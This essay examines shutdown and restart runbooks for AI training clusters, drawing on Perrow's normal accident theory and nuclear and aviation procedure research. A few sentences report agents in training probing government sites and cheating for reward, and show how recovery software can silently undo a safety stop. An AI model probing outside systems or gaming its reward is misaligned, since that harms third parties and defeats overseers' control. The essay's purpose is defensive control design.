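# Shutdown and restart procedures for AI training infrastructure: binding runbooks and operator judgement

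## What stopping and restarting a training cluster involves

A training cluster is a large group of computers that work together to produce an artificial intelligence model. Accelerator chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), do most of the arithmetic. A training run is a single job that trains one model on many of these chips, often for weeks or months. Large runs get interrupted because chips and cables fail, software crashes, and engineers halt the job to change its code or data. Each time, the operator (an engineer on duty or, often, an automated system) has to stop whatever is still running, deal with the cause, and restart the job from a saved copy.

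Operators of large computer systems usually write down the steps for stopping and restarting them in a runbook, a procedure for one named situation. Each step can be required or only recommended. Which is wiser depends a good deal on what happens when the machinery stops, and "stopping the cluster" can mean more than one thing.

### The layers of a cluster

A cluster has layers, and a stop at one of them can leave others running.

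Power and cooling form the lowest layer of the cluster. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of building a family of language models, describes a run on up to 16,384 GPUs rated at 700 watts each, or more than 11 megawatts for the chips alone. Cutting the power immediately ends every process on the affected machines and wipes their working memory. Files already in storage survive, and machines on a different power supply keep running. Starting or stopping a whole job can also change a data centre's power demand by tens of megawatts, so even a stop ordered at a higher layer affects this one.

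The network comes next, and a cluster often has more than one. The 504-GPU cluster in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by the infrastructure company Lablup, has physically separate networks for traffic between GPUs, for storage and for management. If the GPU network goes down, training cannot continue, but the machines stay on and engineers can still reach them over the management network. The job may hang instead of ending, and *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts the wait before the communication library times out at 30 or 60 minutes. Cutting the cluster's connection to the outside world stops whatever the model was doing on the internet, but training can continue.

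The scheduler is the program that assigns machines to jobs and starts the jobs on them. Switching it off generally prevents new jobs from starting but leaves the current ones running. Operators ordinarily stop a run by cancelling its job through the scheduler, but a successor may already be waiting in the queue. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of language models, recommends queuing a successor as a convenience. Its engineers had to resubmit their job by hand after every error, and in Slurm, a widely used scheduler, a dependency between jobs can queue the next one with less human effort.

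The training job runs above the scheduler and consists of the processes that adjust the model's parameters. Conventional training is synchronous, meaning all GPUs exchange results at every step, so one failed GPU can halt thousands. Killing the job stops training on every GPU but leaves the saved copies of the model in storage. In newer designs, a single failure is less likely to stop the whole job. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes dividing Meta's GPUs into replicas of several thousand each. When a GPU fails, only its replica goes offline, and the others keep training.

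Reinforcement learning (RL) runs add two more layers, inference servers and sandboxes. In an RL run, the model acts, often with tools and code, and the training algorithm rewards it for results. Inference servers run the current version of the model to generate its next action, and sandboxes, which are isolated software environments, carry that action out. Stopping inference prevents new actions, but a command the model has already issued keeps running in its sandbox.

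The sandboxes may run on different machines from the model. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform of nearly 160 CPU nodes that holds around 380,000 sandboxes at its peak. A single gateway connects them to the GPU servers, and some sandboxes can reach outside networks. A sandbox ends when the training software stops it or its time limit runs out, so killing the training job stops the learning but may not stop activity in the sandboxes.

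### How often runs stop

The best-known record of training interruptions dates from 2024, when Meta counted 466 during 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model. Of these, 47 were planned, either by engineers or through automated maintenance, and 419 were unexpected. About 78% of the unexpected interruptions came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. People had to intervene significantly only three times, and the run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training.

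The average gap between these failures was 3.1 hours, based on 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days. Writers often give it as 2.78 hours, which Wan and colleagues call the interval between hardware failures, but that figure counts all 466 interruptions, including planned ones.

Later publications count slightly different things, so the table below converts their figures to a rough common scale. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts, assuming eight GPUs per server for Meta's 2026 run, as in the Llama 3 cluster.

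| Source and run | GPUs | What it counts | Average gap | Per 1,000 GPUs per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,384 | 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days | 3.1 hours | 0.47 |
| Wan and colleagues, first run | 9,600 | 155 resolved incidents in three months, without planned code and data changes | 14 hours | 0.18 |
| Wan and colleagues, second run | 9,600 | 94 resolved incidents in one month, on the same basis | 8 hours | 0.33 |
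| Salpekar and colleagues | about 32,000 | 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day | 2.6 hours | 0.29 |
| *From Detection to Recovery* | 504 | 17 failure events in 55 days | 78 hours | 0.61 |

The rates per chip differ by a factor of about three, while the clusters differ in size by a factor of sixty, so the number of stops grows roughly with the number of chips. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for clusters, cites an estimate based on network links alone. If each link fails on average once in five years, a cluster with 100,000 links loses its first job in under half an hour.

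Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. I would not rely on the exact number, because scaling up their own failure rate at 32,000 GPUs in proportion gives a failure about every 50 minutes.

The recovery times, though, were measured. A synchronous restart at that scale takes up to 10 minutes, so if a failure came every 18 minutes, the cluster could train for as little as 8 of them, or 44% of the time. Letting the healthy replicas keep training cuts the stall to 3 minutes and raises the useful share to 80%.

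### Checkpoints and automatic recovery

A training job can resume after a stop because it regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of its state that includes the model's parameters and the training algorithm's internal state. After a failure, the job loads the latest checkpoint and repeats the work it had done since saving it.

Saving often wastes time on saves, and saving rarely wastes work when something breaks. Suppose a save takes C minutes, failures come on average M minutes apart, and the job saves every T minutes. Saving then costs a share C/T of the time. Failures cost a share of about T/(2M), because each one destroys half an interval of work on average. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) shows that the half holds whatever the statistical distribution of the failures. The sum of the two costs is smallest where they are equal, which gives

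T = √(2 × C × M)

This is Young's rule of 1974, which Daly later refined to include recovery time. For Llama 3, M is 3.1 hours, or 186 minutes. If a save takes one minute (an assumed figure), T is the square root of 372, or about 19 minutes, and each failure wipes out about 10 minutes of work. Saves and repeated work together take up roughly a tenth of the machine time, not counting the restart itself.

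Faster saves greatly shorten the interval the rule gives. Wan and colleagues copy the state in the background, so each save pauses training for 0.04 seconds or less. At Llama 3's failure rate, the interval would then be about half a minute, and in practice they save after every training step.

Their system recovers from failures automatically, using monitoring software that checks the machines every few seconds. If the monitoring data clearly identifies one faulty machine, the controller stops the job, removes that machine, wakes a standby that has already passed its tests, and restarts from a checkpoint. If the cause is unclear, the software runs diagnostic tests on the stopped machines. If every test passes, it treats the fault as temporary, such as a loose link, and restarts the job. If the job fails again, it undoes recent code changes, and after that it replays parts of the job to find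 a machine that computes incorrectly. Across 19 large jobs, removing a clearly identified machine resolved about 33% of failures, and restarting without other changes resolved another 23%.

The designers put speed ahead of diagnosis. They remove a whole group of machines to get rid of one or two bad ones, because leaving GPUs idle costs more than losing a few healthy servers. On a three-month run, this approach kept productive time as high as 97%.

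Smaller operators do less well. In *From Detection to Recovery*, automatic retries came at a median interval of 11 minutes, and a third of the retry sequences (4 of 12) ended in a working job, compared with 12.5% for manual recovery. The comparison is weak evidence because the sample is so small. However, the 12 sequences contained 73 attempts, which suggests that the software kept restarting jobs while the faults were still present.

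### Runs in which the model acts

Loading a checkpoint restores an ordinary run, but an RL run with tools has more state to restore. *Belayer* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an unfinished episode (one attempt by the model at one task) consists of the text that the model has seen and written so far, the files in its sandbox, and the processes running there. All three have to come from the same moment. Otherwise, the text can show that the model installed a package that is no longer there, or the sandbox can contain a file whose creation the text does not record.

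An interruption during an action is worse, because the software may be unable to determine whether the action had no effect, a partial effect or its full effect. Either repeating or skipping the action can then do damage. *Belayer* avoids the problem by freezing the sandbox between actions, saving files and processes together, and accepting the copy only once both are complete. After a failure, the model resumes from the last accepted copy and generates its next action from scratch.

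Faults can also corrupt what the model learns. In one test, Zhou and colleagues injected an out-of-memory error, and the model treated the error as part of the task and tried to fix a memory problem that did not exist. A fault probability of 0.5% affected about 9% of episodes because each episode has many steps at which a fault can occur. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a safeguard that keeps a permanent log of every sandbox command and its result, so the system can resume an episode after an interruption.

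*Belayer* guarantees recovery only where the sandbox blocks all writes to outside systems. If an agent has posted a message or changed a record on somebody else's server, loading a checkpoint does not undo it. Computer scientists call this the output commit problem, and *ACRFence* (2026) finds that language models make it harder. Conventional software can recognise a repeated request because it is identical to the earlier one, but a restored model words its request slightly differently, so the duplicate goes undetected. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) gives the example of a payment sent twice.

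### Fault stops and safety stops

Automatic recovery is based on the assumption that the equipment is at fault and the model is fine. That suits a fault stop, which is caused by broken hardware, software, power or cooling. But in a safety stop, somebody halts the run because of what the model did or might do, or because its containment is in doubt. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, counted two such halts at OpenAI within three months. The second ended on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

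If nobody had switched off the ByteDance restart logic, it would undo a safety stop. The GPUs would be healthy and pass every test, so the software would class the trouble as a temporary fault and restart the job with the same model and sandbox settings that led somebody to stop it.

Other recovery features can also keep work running after an operator tries to stop it. A successor in the Slurm queue can start once the cancelled job is gone. If an operator takes down one of Meta's replicas, the rest continue training. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) aims to keep the model generating while the trainer recovers, so agents may keep acting after a safety stop. *Belayer* has a standby that replaces a dead inference worker within about a second, and a worker that an operator has killed presumably looks much like one that crashed. These features are good engineering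 for routine faults, such as a bad memory chip, where waiting for human approval would only delay the repair.

The checkpoint rule has a similar limitation. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) shows that the rule holds only when operators detect an error in much less time than the interval between saves. Monitoring software detects most hardware failures within seconds or minutes, but misconduct by a model may take days to surface. If the system saves every 19 minutes and the misconduct goes undetected for two days, it will save about 150 checkpoints in that time. A system that keeps only the latest few will have no copy from before the misconduct began.

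Operators cannot always tell at the time which kind of stop is under way. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that agents in training frequently try to earn reward by cheating, or crash their environments by accident. DeepSeek's software counts such a crash as a failed episode. But from the outside, a crashed sandbox could equally mean a bad disk, and recovery software may restart the job before anyone has looked. An operator can prevent that with a hold, which stops the job from restarting until a named person or body releases it. This works only if someone has already built the hold and decided when to use it.

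The runbook's author has to make that kind of decision for every step between the order to stop and the first resumed training step. The operator must carry out a mandatory step as written unless a stated exception applies. This protects against haste and against software that restarts automatically, but it also binds an engineer who can see that the current failure differs from the one the author had in mind.

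## What normal accident theory says about rules and discretion

People in dangerous industries have argued for decades about when operators should have to follow rules and when they should use their own judgement. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known account of why neither approach works everywhere. He developed it after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and it rests on two properties of a system.

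### Complexity and coupling

The first property is interactive complexity. In a complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned, or that its operators cannot see or quickly understand. In a linear system, failures spread along expected paths. For example, when a machine on an assembly line breaks, the next one runs out of parts.

The second property is coupling. Two parts are tightly coupled when there is no slack between them, so a change in one affects the other before anyone can intervene. Loose coupling means there is a buffer, such as spare time, spare stock or another way of doing the job.

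Perrow treated the two properties as independent and plotted industries on a grid. The table shows the grid's four corners, with some of his examples and the kind of authority he thought each corner needs.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams: central authority | Nuclear plants, aircraft, nuclear weapons: central and local authority at once |
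| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing: either works | Universities, research firms: local authority |

Systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have accidents that no one foresaw. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts and 161,700 groups of three, and engineers cannot work out in advance what happens when each combination fails together. Some combination will probably have a surprising effect, even if every failure in it is trivial and has its own backup. Tight coupling then lets the trouble spread before the operators understand it. More safeguards may not help, because each safeguard is another part that can interact with the rest. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped to cause the meltdown.

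Perrow called these system accidents, or normal accidents. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of the book, explains that "normal" means the accident follows from how the system is built, not that such accidents are frequent. If the designers had anticipated how the failures combined, the accident would count as a component failure accident.

### The dilemma over authority

Complexity and tight coupling require an organisation to work in opposite ways. In a tightly coupled system, harm spreads too fast for discussion, and improvising in one part can disrupt another. Central management therefore has to choose the responses in advance, drill people in them, and expect them to obey without question.

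Whoever chose the prescribed responses for a complex system could not have foreseen every failure. The operators closest to a failure are the first to see unusual signs, so they need freedom to investigate, try something, and depart from the plan if it does not fit.

A system with both properties needs both kinds of authority in the same few minutes. The drilled response may be wrong for a failure that nobody imagined, but improvising may take too long or make matters worse. Perrow thought no organisation could meet both demands well, so he proposed changing the system or giving it up. In a later essay in The Montreal Review, *Normal Accidents Living with High Risk Technologies*, he recalled concluding in 1984 that society should abandon existing nuclear plants because nobody could split them into modules or decentralise them.

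### Authority that moves

Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, who studied US Navy aircraft carriers at sea, thought they had found an organisation that combines central control with local discretion. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), they describe a carrier as a steep hierarchy on paper that becomes nearly flat during flight operations, because events on deck move too quickly for appeals up the chain of command. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has the authority, and the duty, to suspend flight operations immediately under the proper circumstances. Superiors may review the decision afterwards, but they do not punish the sailor for being wrong.

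La Porte and Consolini (1991) argue that in high-reliability organisations, such as air traffic control and electricity grids, rank governs in quiet periods, but authority moves to the people with the relevant skill when the tempo rises. If so, an organisation can avoid the dilemma between centralised and decentralised control by switching between the two.

The carriers had many written rules. Rochlin and colleagues call them "the book of historical errors", meaning that they forbid actions known to have ended badly but offer little guidance on the best action. The sailors also used their discretion under close watch. Before each landing, crews set four engines that control the arresting cables, and up to a dozen people might listen in to catch a mistake. In 250,000 landings, which required about a million settings, the USS *Enterprise* had no recorded setting error that lost an aircraft.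 An engineer working alone on a night shift has much less protection from their own mistakes.

Scott Sagan tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the record of US nuclear weapons. This was a hard case for Perrow's theory, because few organisations have stronger reasons to avoid an accident. In formerly classified archives, Sagan found a series of close calls, which he took as support for Perrow. Satellites, armed aircraft and command posts were connected in ways that could turn small errors into major false alarms.

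But no weapon had detonated by accident. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) observes that the same record could show how lucky the military was or how well its defences worked. I think the record at least shows that discipline and backups had not removed the surprising interactions.

### Reliability is not safety

Leveson and colleagues object more fundamentally that both schools treat accidents as failures of parts. Reliability is the probability that a part meets its specification, whereas safety is freedom from unacceptable losses and is a property of the whole system. When the Mars Polar Lander opened its legs during descent, its sensors produced a brief false signal, as engineers knew they would. The software treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines, so the craft crashed even though every part had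 met its specification.

Restart software that undoes a safety stop would cause an accident of this kind, because it would be working as its designers intended. A high share of productive time is therefore not evidence that a cluster is safe. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) likewise finds that many approaches to safety in AI improve functionality instead. Standby machines are another example, because they protect against random breakdowns but not design mistakes, and they give an operator more things to switch off.

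The carrier evidence also supports narrower discretion than it first seems to. Leveson and colleagues note that a junior sailor's authority extends only to aborting a landing, which puts the aircraft in a safe state. The sailor needs to know very little about the rest of the ship to make that decision. At a busy airport, however, a pilot who abandons a landing can come too close to an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway, a risk the pilot cannot see from the cockpit.

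Operators who ignored a procedure have sometimes prevented an accident, but they have frequently caused losses. They usually get the information that distinguishes the two cases only afterwards. This seems to me the strongest argument for mandatory steps, because an engineer who is sure that the runbook is wrong may feel equally sure in both cases.

### Where a training cluster falls

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argued that many AI systems are both complex and tightly coupled, the combination Perrow considered dangerous. They are opaque, and they can act faster than a human supervisor can follow. Monitors and tripwires may make them more complex. Maas also argued that operators face Perrow's dilemma, because they want to automate for speed but also to decentralise so that people can respond flexibly to errors.

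His examples were deployed systems, such as trading algorithms and weapons, and his argument does not automatically apply to a training cluster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) says that anyone who applies the theory to a particular AI deployment has to describe the interactions involved. For a cluster, that means describing them layer by layer. The placings below are judgements based on published designs, and a different design would change them.

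| Layer | Coupling | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Power and cooling | Tight: a power cut ends every process at once | Mostly linear, although large jobs change the site's power demand when they start or stop |
| GPU network | Tight in synchronous training: one break can stall the job | Mostly linear, although a hung job may not reveal its cause |
| Scheduler | Loose: jobs can wait in a queue | Partly complex: a cancellation can release a queued successor |
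| Training job | Tight if synchronous, looser if divided into replicas | Mostly linear: most faults end in a stop and a reload |
| Inference servers | Tight: a standby can take over in about a second | Complex: a deliberate kill can look like a crash |
| Sandboxes | Loose between sandboxes, tight at a shared gateway | Complex: the model chooses the actions, and some reach outside systems |

An ordinary training run is tightly coupled but fairly linear, so it is closer to a dam than to a nuclear plant. Its most common failures are component failures that the designers expected, and people seldom had to intervene in the Llama 3 run. By Perrow's reasoning, fixed central rules suit such a run, and they can be implemented in software.

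An RL run with tools uses much of the same equipment but falls in the complex corner of the grid, because the model's own actions become part of the system. The possible losses also change, but the grid, as Leveson and colleagues complain, covers only how likely an accident is, not how bad it would be. A crashed training job wastes some GPU time, whereas an agent that breaks into someone else's server harms people unconnected with the cluster. A company that runs both kinds of job on one cluster should probably give them different rules.

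### Stopping simplifies, restarting reconnects

Stopping a cluster usually makes it simpler, because processes that have ended cannot interact and a model that is not running cannot take further actions. Like the sailor's abort, a stop moves the system towards a safe state, and the person who orders it need not understand the cause of the failure. One drilled sequence can therefore deal with many different failures, including ones its author did not foresee, so the dilemma between rules and discretion mostly disappears.

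The exceptions resemble the busy airport, because a stop at one layer can leave another running or disturb the site's power supply. Training people to make better decisions in the moment would help only a little, since no one person can see all the layers. It is better to design a stop procedure that accounts for these effects and have operators follow it as written.

Restarting restores the couplings between components. The GPUs exchange results again, the inference servers send commands to the sandboxes, and the sandboxes may regain access to outside networks. Engineers may also have changed the code in the meantime, so the restart can combine parts that nobody has yet seen work together. Operators have much more time than during the shutdown, though. Idle GPUs are expensive, but if the shutdown was complete, no harm is spreading inside the cluster while people think.

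A stopped cluster is therefore complex and, for the moment, loosely coupled, so Perrow's grid would leave its restart to local judgement. I think that is only partly right, because the decision needs information from several layers. A network engineer can judge whether the network is healthy, but a healthy network doesn't mean the sandboxes are secure. A mistaken restart also moves the system towards danger, whereas a mistaken abort moves it away. The carrier rule would let anyone on duty refuse or interrupt a restart, but it doesn't justify letting one person approve it alone.

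Commercial pressure can leave operators too little time to investigate a problem. The researchers watched carriers in peacetime, when officers could cancel flights in bad weather without major consequences. In wartime, as Leveson and colleagues point out, safe landings compete with other goals. Even in peacetime, Rochlin and colleagues found the Navy reluctant to admit that it was not ready until a situation was far advanced. A company that is racing its competitors and paying for idle chips has similar reasons to hurry. A binding rule that requires a hold makes room for judgement by protecting the time people need to investigate.

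### How far to trust the grid

All this depends on placing systems correctly on the grid, and Perrow never gave a way to measure either property. He admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred them from a rough idea of how often each industry had accidents. That would make the theory circular, because a good safety record would count as evidence of loose coupling.

Leveson and colleagues also find that Perrow's predictions match accident records poorly. He classed commercial aviation as complex and tightly coupled, the most dangerous combination, but it has very few accidents. He put manufacturing in the safest category, although it includes refineries and chemical plants. They think he should have looked at particular designs instead of classifying whole industries. Air traffic control, for example, is safe partly because engineers deliberately loosened its coupling, with separate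 sectors and wide gaps between aircraft. They add that complexity and coupling are not independent, since coupling contributes to complexity.

The definition of a normal accident has also shifted. In The Montreal Review, Perrow excludes Chernobyl and Fukushima because he counts an accident as normal only if everyone was trying very hard to be safe. Excluding the two worst nuclear accidents makes the theory difficult to refute as an account of nuclear risk.

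In a cluster, engineers can measure coupling by recording how many machines stop when one fails and how long they have before the effect spreads. By that measure, a synchronous run is more tightly coupled than one divided into replicas. Complexity is harder to measure. A rehearsal may reveal an interaction missing from the runbook, but a smooth rehearsal does not prove that none remain.

I would use the grid to find steps that need a closer look, not to predict how often a cluster will have accidents. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses Perrow in roughly this way, to separate linear from non-linear paths to harm. For the non-linear ones, it recommends techniques such as systems-theoretic process analysis, which identifies commands that are safe in one state of a system and dangerous in another. "Restart the job" is such a command, because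 it is the right response to a bad memory chip but the wrong one after a safety stop. Whoever writes a runbook can check every step for this problem without first deciding where the cluster belongs on the grid.

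## How written procedures perform in use

A step that passes that check on paper can still fail in use if the people on duty follow it when it does not fit the situation, or depart from it when it does. Safety researchers have studied both problems for decades, mostly in nuclear control rooms and cockpits, and they disagree about which is the greater concern.

### Two views of a rule

*Working to rule, or working safely?* (Hale and Borys, 2013) reviews research since 1986 on workplace safety rules and identifies two opposed views of them. In the top-down view, rules set fixed and comprehensive limits on what workers may do, and a violation is bad behaviour that managers should suppress. In the bottom-up view, rules develop from local practice, and competence is largely the ability to adapt them to situations more varied than any rule can cover. The review does not choose between the two views,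 and Hale and Borys's follow-up paper draws on both, making monitoring and revising the rules central to managing them.

Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, criticises an aircraft manufacturer's study for looking only at accidents. The study named deviation from basic procedure as a primary factor in almost 100 of them, which seems to support the top-down view. But if pilots deviate just as often on flights that land safely, deviation doesn't explain the accidents.

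He also doubts that people could do their jobs if they followed every rule, noting that workers in a labour dispute can disrupt an organisation by working to rule. Aircraft mechanics may have half an hour to deal with several faults before the next flight, sometimes without the right tools or parts. Their supervisors take a signature as proof that the mechanic followed the procedure, while the mechanics take it to mean that they got the job done despite the obstacles.

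Dekker's main point is that operators can fail either by sticking to a procedure that does not fit or by adapting it without knowing enough to do so safely. His example is Swissair Flight 111, which crashed off Nova Scotia in 1998, killing all 229 people on board. After smoke appeared in the cockpit, the co-pilot wanted to descend quickly and dump fuel early so they could land. The captain insisted on working through the smoke checklists, and the fire made the aircraft uncontrollable.

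Dekker took this account from a newspaper article. Canada's Transportation Safety Board later concluded that the crew could not have landed at Halifax in time even if they had headed there at the first unusual smell. The case illustrates the dilemma well, but it does not show that following the checklist caused any deaths.

More pressure to comply does not remove the dilemma. It makes people want more evidence before they depart from a procedure, and gathering evidence takes time. Some simple arithmetic shows the trade-off. Let p be the probability, given what the operator knows, that the procedure does not fit. Following a procedure that does not fit causes a loss F, and departing from one that does fit causes a loss D. Departing is the better bet when p × F is greater than (1 − p) × D, which means

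p > D / (D + F)

If mistakenly departing from the procedure would do nine times as much harm as mistakenly following it, the operator should be at least 90% sure that departing is right before doing so. The threat of punishment makes a mistaken departure worse for the operator but not for anyone else, so it can lead the operator to require too much certainty. Training instead helps the operator estimate more accurately how likely departing is to be right.

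Dekker therefore wants organisations to train people to judge when and how to adapt, though he admits that researchers did not yet know how to teach this. Critics of the bottom-up view include Cooper (2020), whose *The Emperor has no clothes* attacks Safety-II, a newer school that treats frontline adaptation as a main source of safety.

### Three Mile Island and symptom-based procedures

At Three Mile Island in March 1979, operators applied a sound rule to the wrong situation because they misunderstood what was happening. The pumps that supplied water to the plant's steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened on the pressurizer, the tank that regulates pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit, and then stuck open. An indicator light suggested that the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the command to close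 it.

Coolant escaped for more than two hours. Steam formed elsewhere in the circuit and pushed water into the pressurizer. The operators saw the water level in the pressurizer rise and concluded that the circuit held too much water. Their training had taught them not to let the pressurizer fill up, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost coolant, and about half of the reactor core melted.

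Emergency procedures at the time were mostly event-based. Each dealt with one kind of accident, such as a broken steam pipe, so operators had to identify what had happened before they could find the right instructions. If they misidentified it, or if two faults occurred together, the instructions could make matters worse. After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plant owners to reanalyse possible accidents and write new procedures that start from symptoms.

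*An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994) describes procedures of this type. Once the reactor has shut down, the crew opens the same entry procedure whatever has gone wrong. A supervising operator reads the steps in order. A typical step gives a reading to check and the expected result, for example that the pressure in the pressurizer is above 1,830 pounds per square inch. If the reading is as expected, the crew moves to the next step. If not, a column headed "response not obtained" gives another action or a different procedure to follow.

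Meanwhile, a technical adviser monitors a few critical safety functions, such as core cooling and the heat sink (the means of carrying heat away from the reactor). Decision diagrams turn the readings into a colour for each function. If a function turns red, restoring it takes priority over the procedure in progress.

This needs less diagnosis because many different faults threaten the same few functions. A reactor that has lost its heat sink needs water in the steam generators, or some other way to shed heat, whether a pump, a valve or a pipe failed. At Three Mile Island, the emergency pumps would have kept running if a rule had let operators cut them back only while temperature and pressure showed the coolant to be safely below boiling. The operators could then have protected the core even if they were wrong about the relief valve.

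The same approach would suit an engineer who cannot tell whether a sandbox crashed because of a bad disk or because of something the model did. Under a symptom-based step, the engineer would check whether any process from that sandbox is still running and whether it can reach an outside network. The engineer should check the machines and the network directly, because a scheduler that lists a job as cancelled may have recorded only the command to cancel it. The light at Three Mile Island likewise showed only the command to close the valve.

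### Thirty-eight simulated emergencies

Roth and colleagues studied how much thinking symptom-based procedures still leave to the crew. At each of two plants, up to 11 crews, usually of four or five people, faced two emergencies on a training simulator. The researchers filmed the crews and noted any actions that the written steps did not call for. After a few exclusions, 38 cases remained.

The table summarises the results. "Injection" means pumping emergency water into the reactor's cooling circuit, and "feedwater" is the water supply to the steam generators.

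| Simulated emergency | Crews | Gap in the written steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coolant leaks into a low-pressure system (plant 1) | 11 | A step required crews to find and isolate the leak, without explaining how | 8 reached one specific explanation for all the symptoms |
| The same leak spreads to another system (plant 2) | 9 | 8 crews could not reach the relevant procedure through the written transitions | All found the first leak, and 5 traced the next one, one of them with an instructor's help |
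| Feedwater stops and a relief valve leaks (plant 1) | 8 | Only a vaguely worded caution allowed crews to start injection | 5 found the leak, and 6 believed they needed an explicit criterion before acting |
| The same, but feedwater returns (plant 2) | 10 | Some steps would have undone the recovery | All 8 crews that reached the harmful valve step skipped it, and all 7 that reached an injection step skipped that, 2 of them wrongly |

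The researchers designed these emergencies to expose gaps in the procedures, so the results show how crews cope with gaps but not how often gaps occur. No crews worked without procedures for comparison, either. Roth and colleagues still credit the procedures with greatly reducing the need to devise a diagnosis and a response in real time.

In the leak emergencies, crews went beyond the procedures by consulting pipe diagrams and alarm printouts and phoning other buildings. An early clue made a large difference. At plant 1, five crews noticed an alarm from the affected system before the reactor shut down, and four of them identified the problem early. Of the six that missed the alarm, four recognised the problem only after a call from another building, one worked it out from indirect signs, and one never located it.

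Plant 2 had a procedure for this leak, but the step leading to it depended on whether there was radiation in a neighbouring building. The researchers timed the leak so the radiation would appear after the crews had passed that step, and the rules for using the procedures gave the crews no reason to go back. Two crews also got caught in a loop between two procedures and had to find their own way out.

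The feedwater emergencies closely resemble the Three Mile Island accident. Feedwater stops, a relief valve leaks while its indicator shows it closed, and the pressurizer level rises as the pressure falls. At plant 1, one crew connected these readings and moved to close a backup valve within about five minutes, while another crew saw the same readings and never found the leak. Three of the eight crews at the plant missed this kind of fault, fifteen years after the accident and with procedures written in response to it.

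#### Waiting for permission

Plant 1 also had the clearest examples of crews failing to adapt. The procedure required them to block the automatic start of injection so that it would not interfere with their attempts to restore feedwater. A caution then warned that they might have to start injection by hand if conditions "degrade". Half the crews did not read the caution aloud, and none mentioned it when they discussed whether to inject. In the debriefing, six of the eight crews believed they could not act until they met an explicit criterion elsewhere in the procedures.

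Holding back was not obviously wrong. Injection would have replaced the leaking coolant but could have delayed the return of feedwater, and the researchers ended the simulations too early to show how long the crews would have waited. But few crews weighed those risks. Most that considered injection rejected it because they could find no instruction to inject.

At plant 2, nine of the ten crews read the caution aloud, and some treated a moderately low water level as a degraded condition. Trained crews at the two plants thus interpreted the same kind of permission differently. An engineer reading a loosely worded deviation clause for the first time during an incident may not realise that it applies.

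#### Skipping steps

In the plant 2 emergency, crews restored feedwater by an unusual route and then returned to a procedure written for the normal one. One step called for closing the valves they were now using. All eight crews that reached that step left the valves open. The underlying guidelines state that such conflicts can arise and that operators will need to use judgement.

The injection step was harder. The procedure required it because pressure was low, but all seven crews that reached it skipped it because they believed they had lowered the pressure themselves by cooling the plant. Five crews were right, but in the other two cases the relief valve was still leaking and the reactor needed the water.

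Crews rarely skipped a step casually. Supervising operators usually first asked their colleagues for an opinion, looked for other signs of a leak, and got approval from the shift supervisor. One, while considering whether to ignore a similar criterion, said "by the letter of the law I don't want to get in trouble here". That crew reached the right decision in about two minutes.

In one of the two mistaken crews, everyone except the supervising operator knew the scenario in advance and supplied readings without interpreting them. The supervising operator was therefore diagnosing alone, and had not found the leak when the simulation ended. In the other crew, the technical adviser noticed that a different reading had crossed a limit that applied throughout the procedure, and the crew started injection.

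A fixed limit therefore corrected a mistaken judgement. But another crew, which had no leak, followed the same kind of limit and started an unnecessary injection, which risked losing feedwater again.

Understanding the plant also helped crews follow the procedures correctly. Three crews missed a transition to another procedure and carried on with the wrong one. All three noticed within two steps, because the next action didn't fit their understanding of the situation. Recovery software lacks this understanding, so it can continue down a wrong branch unless someone has programmed a check.

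Following a procedure and investigating a fault both require attention, and an engineer alone on shift has to alternate between them. In the leak emergencies, crews that divided the two jobs among their members began cooling the plant after 33 minutes on average, compared with 52 minutes for crews that alternated. The groups were small (6 and 10 cases), but the difference was statistically significant.

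### A river landing and the landings that should not happen

The best-known case of pilots departing from a checklist's order is US Airways Flight 1549. In January 2009, the aircraft struck a flock of geese at about 2,800 feet after leaving New York's LaGuardia Airport and lost almost all power in both engines. It landed in the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later, and all 155 people on board survived.

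The airline's three-page checklist for a failure of both engines was written for crews above 20,000 feet with time to work through it. The co-pilot got through about a third of it while the captain flew. The captain had already switched on the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, well before the checklist called for it. The National Transportation Safety Board found that this improved the outcome because it kept power flowing to the flight controls.

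The pilots used the checklist, but they changed its order and stopped using it when it no longer mattered, which is close to what Dekker recommends. However, Dekker's objection to accident statistics also applies to success stories. People remember this flight because it ended well, and a case chosen for its outcome cannot show how often improvising works.

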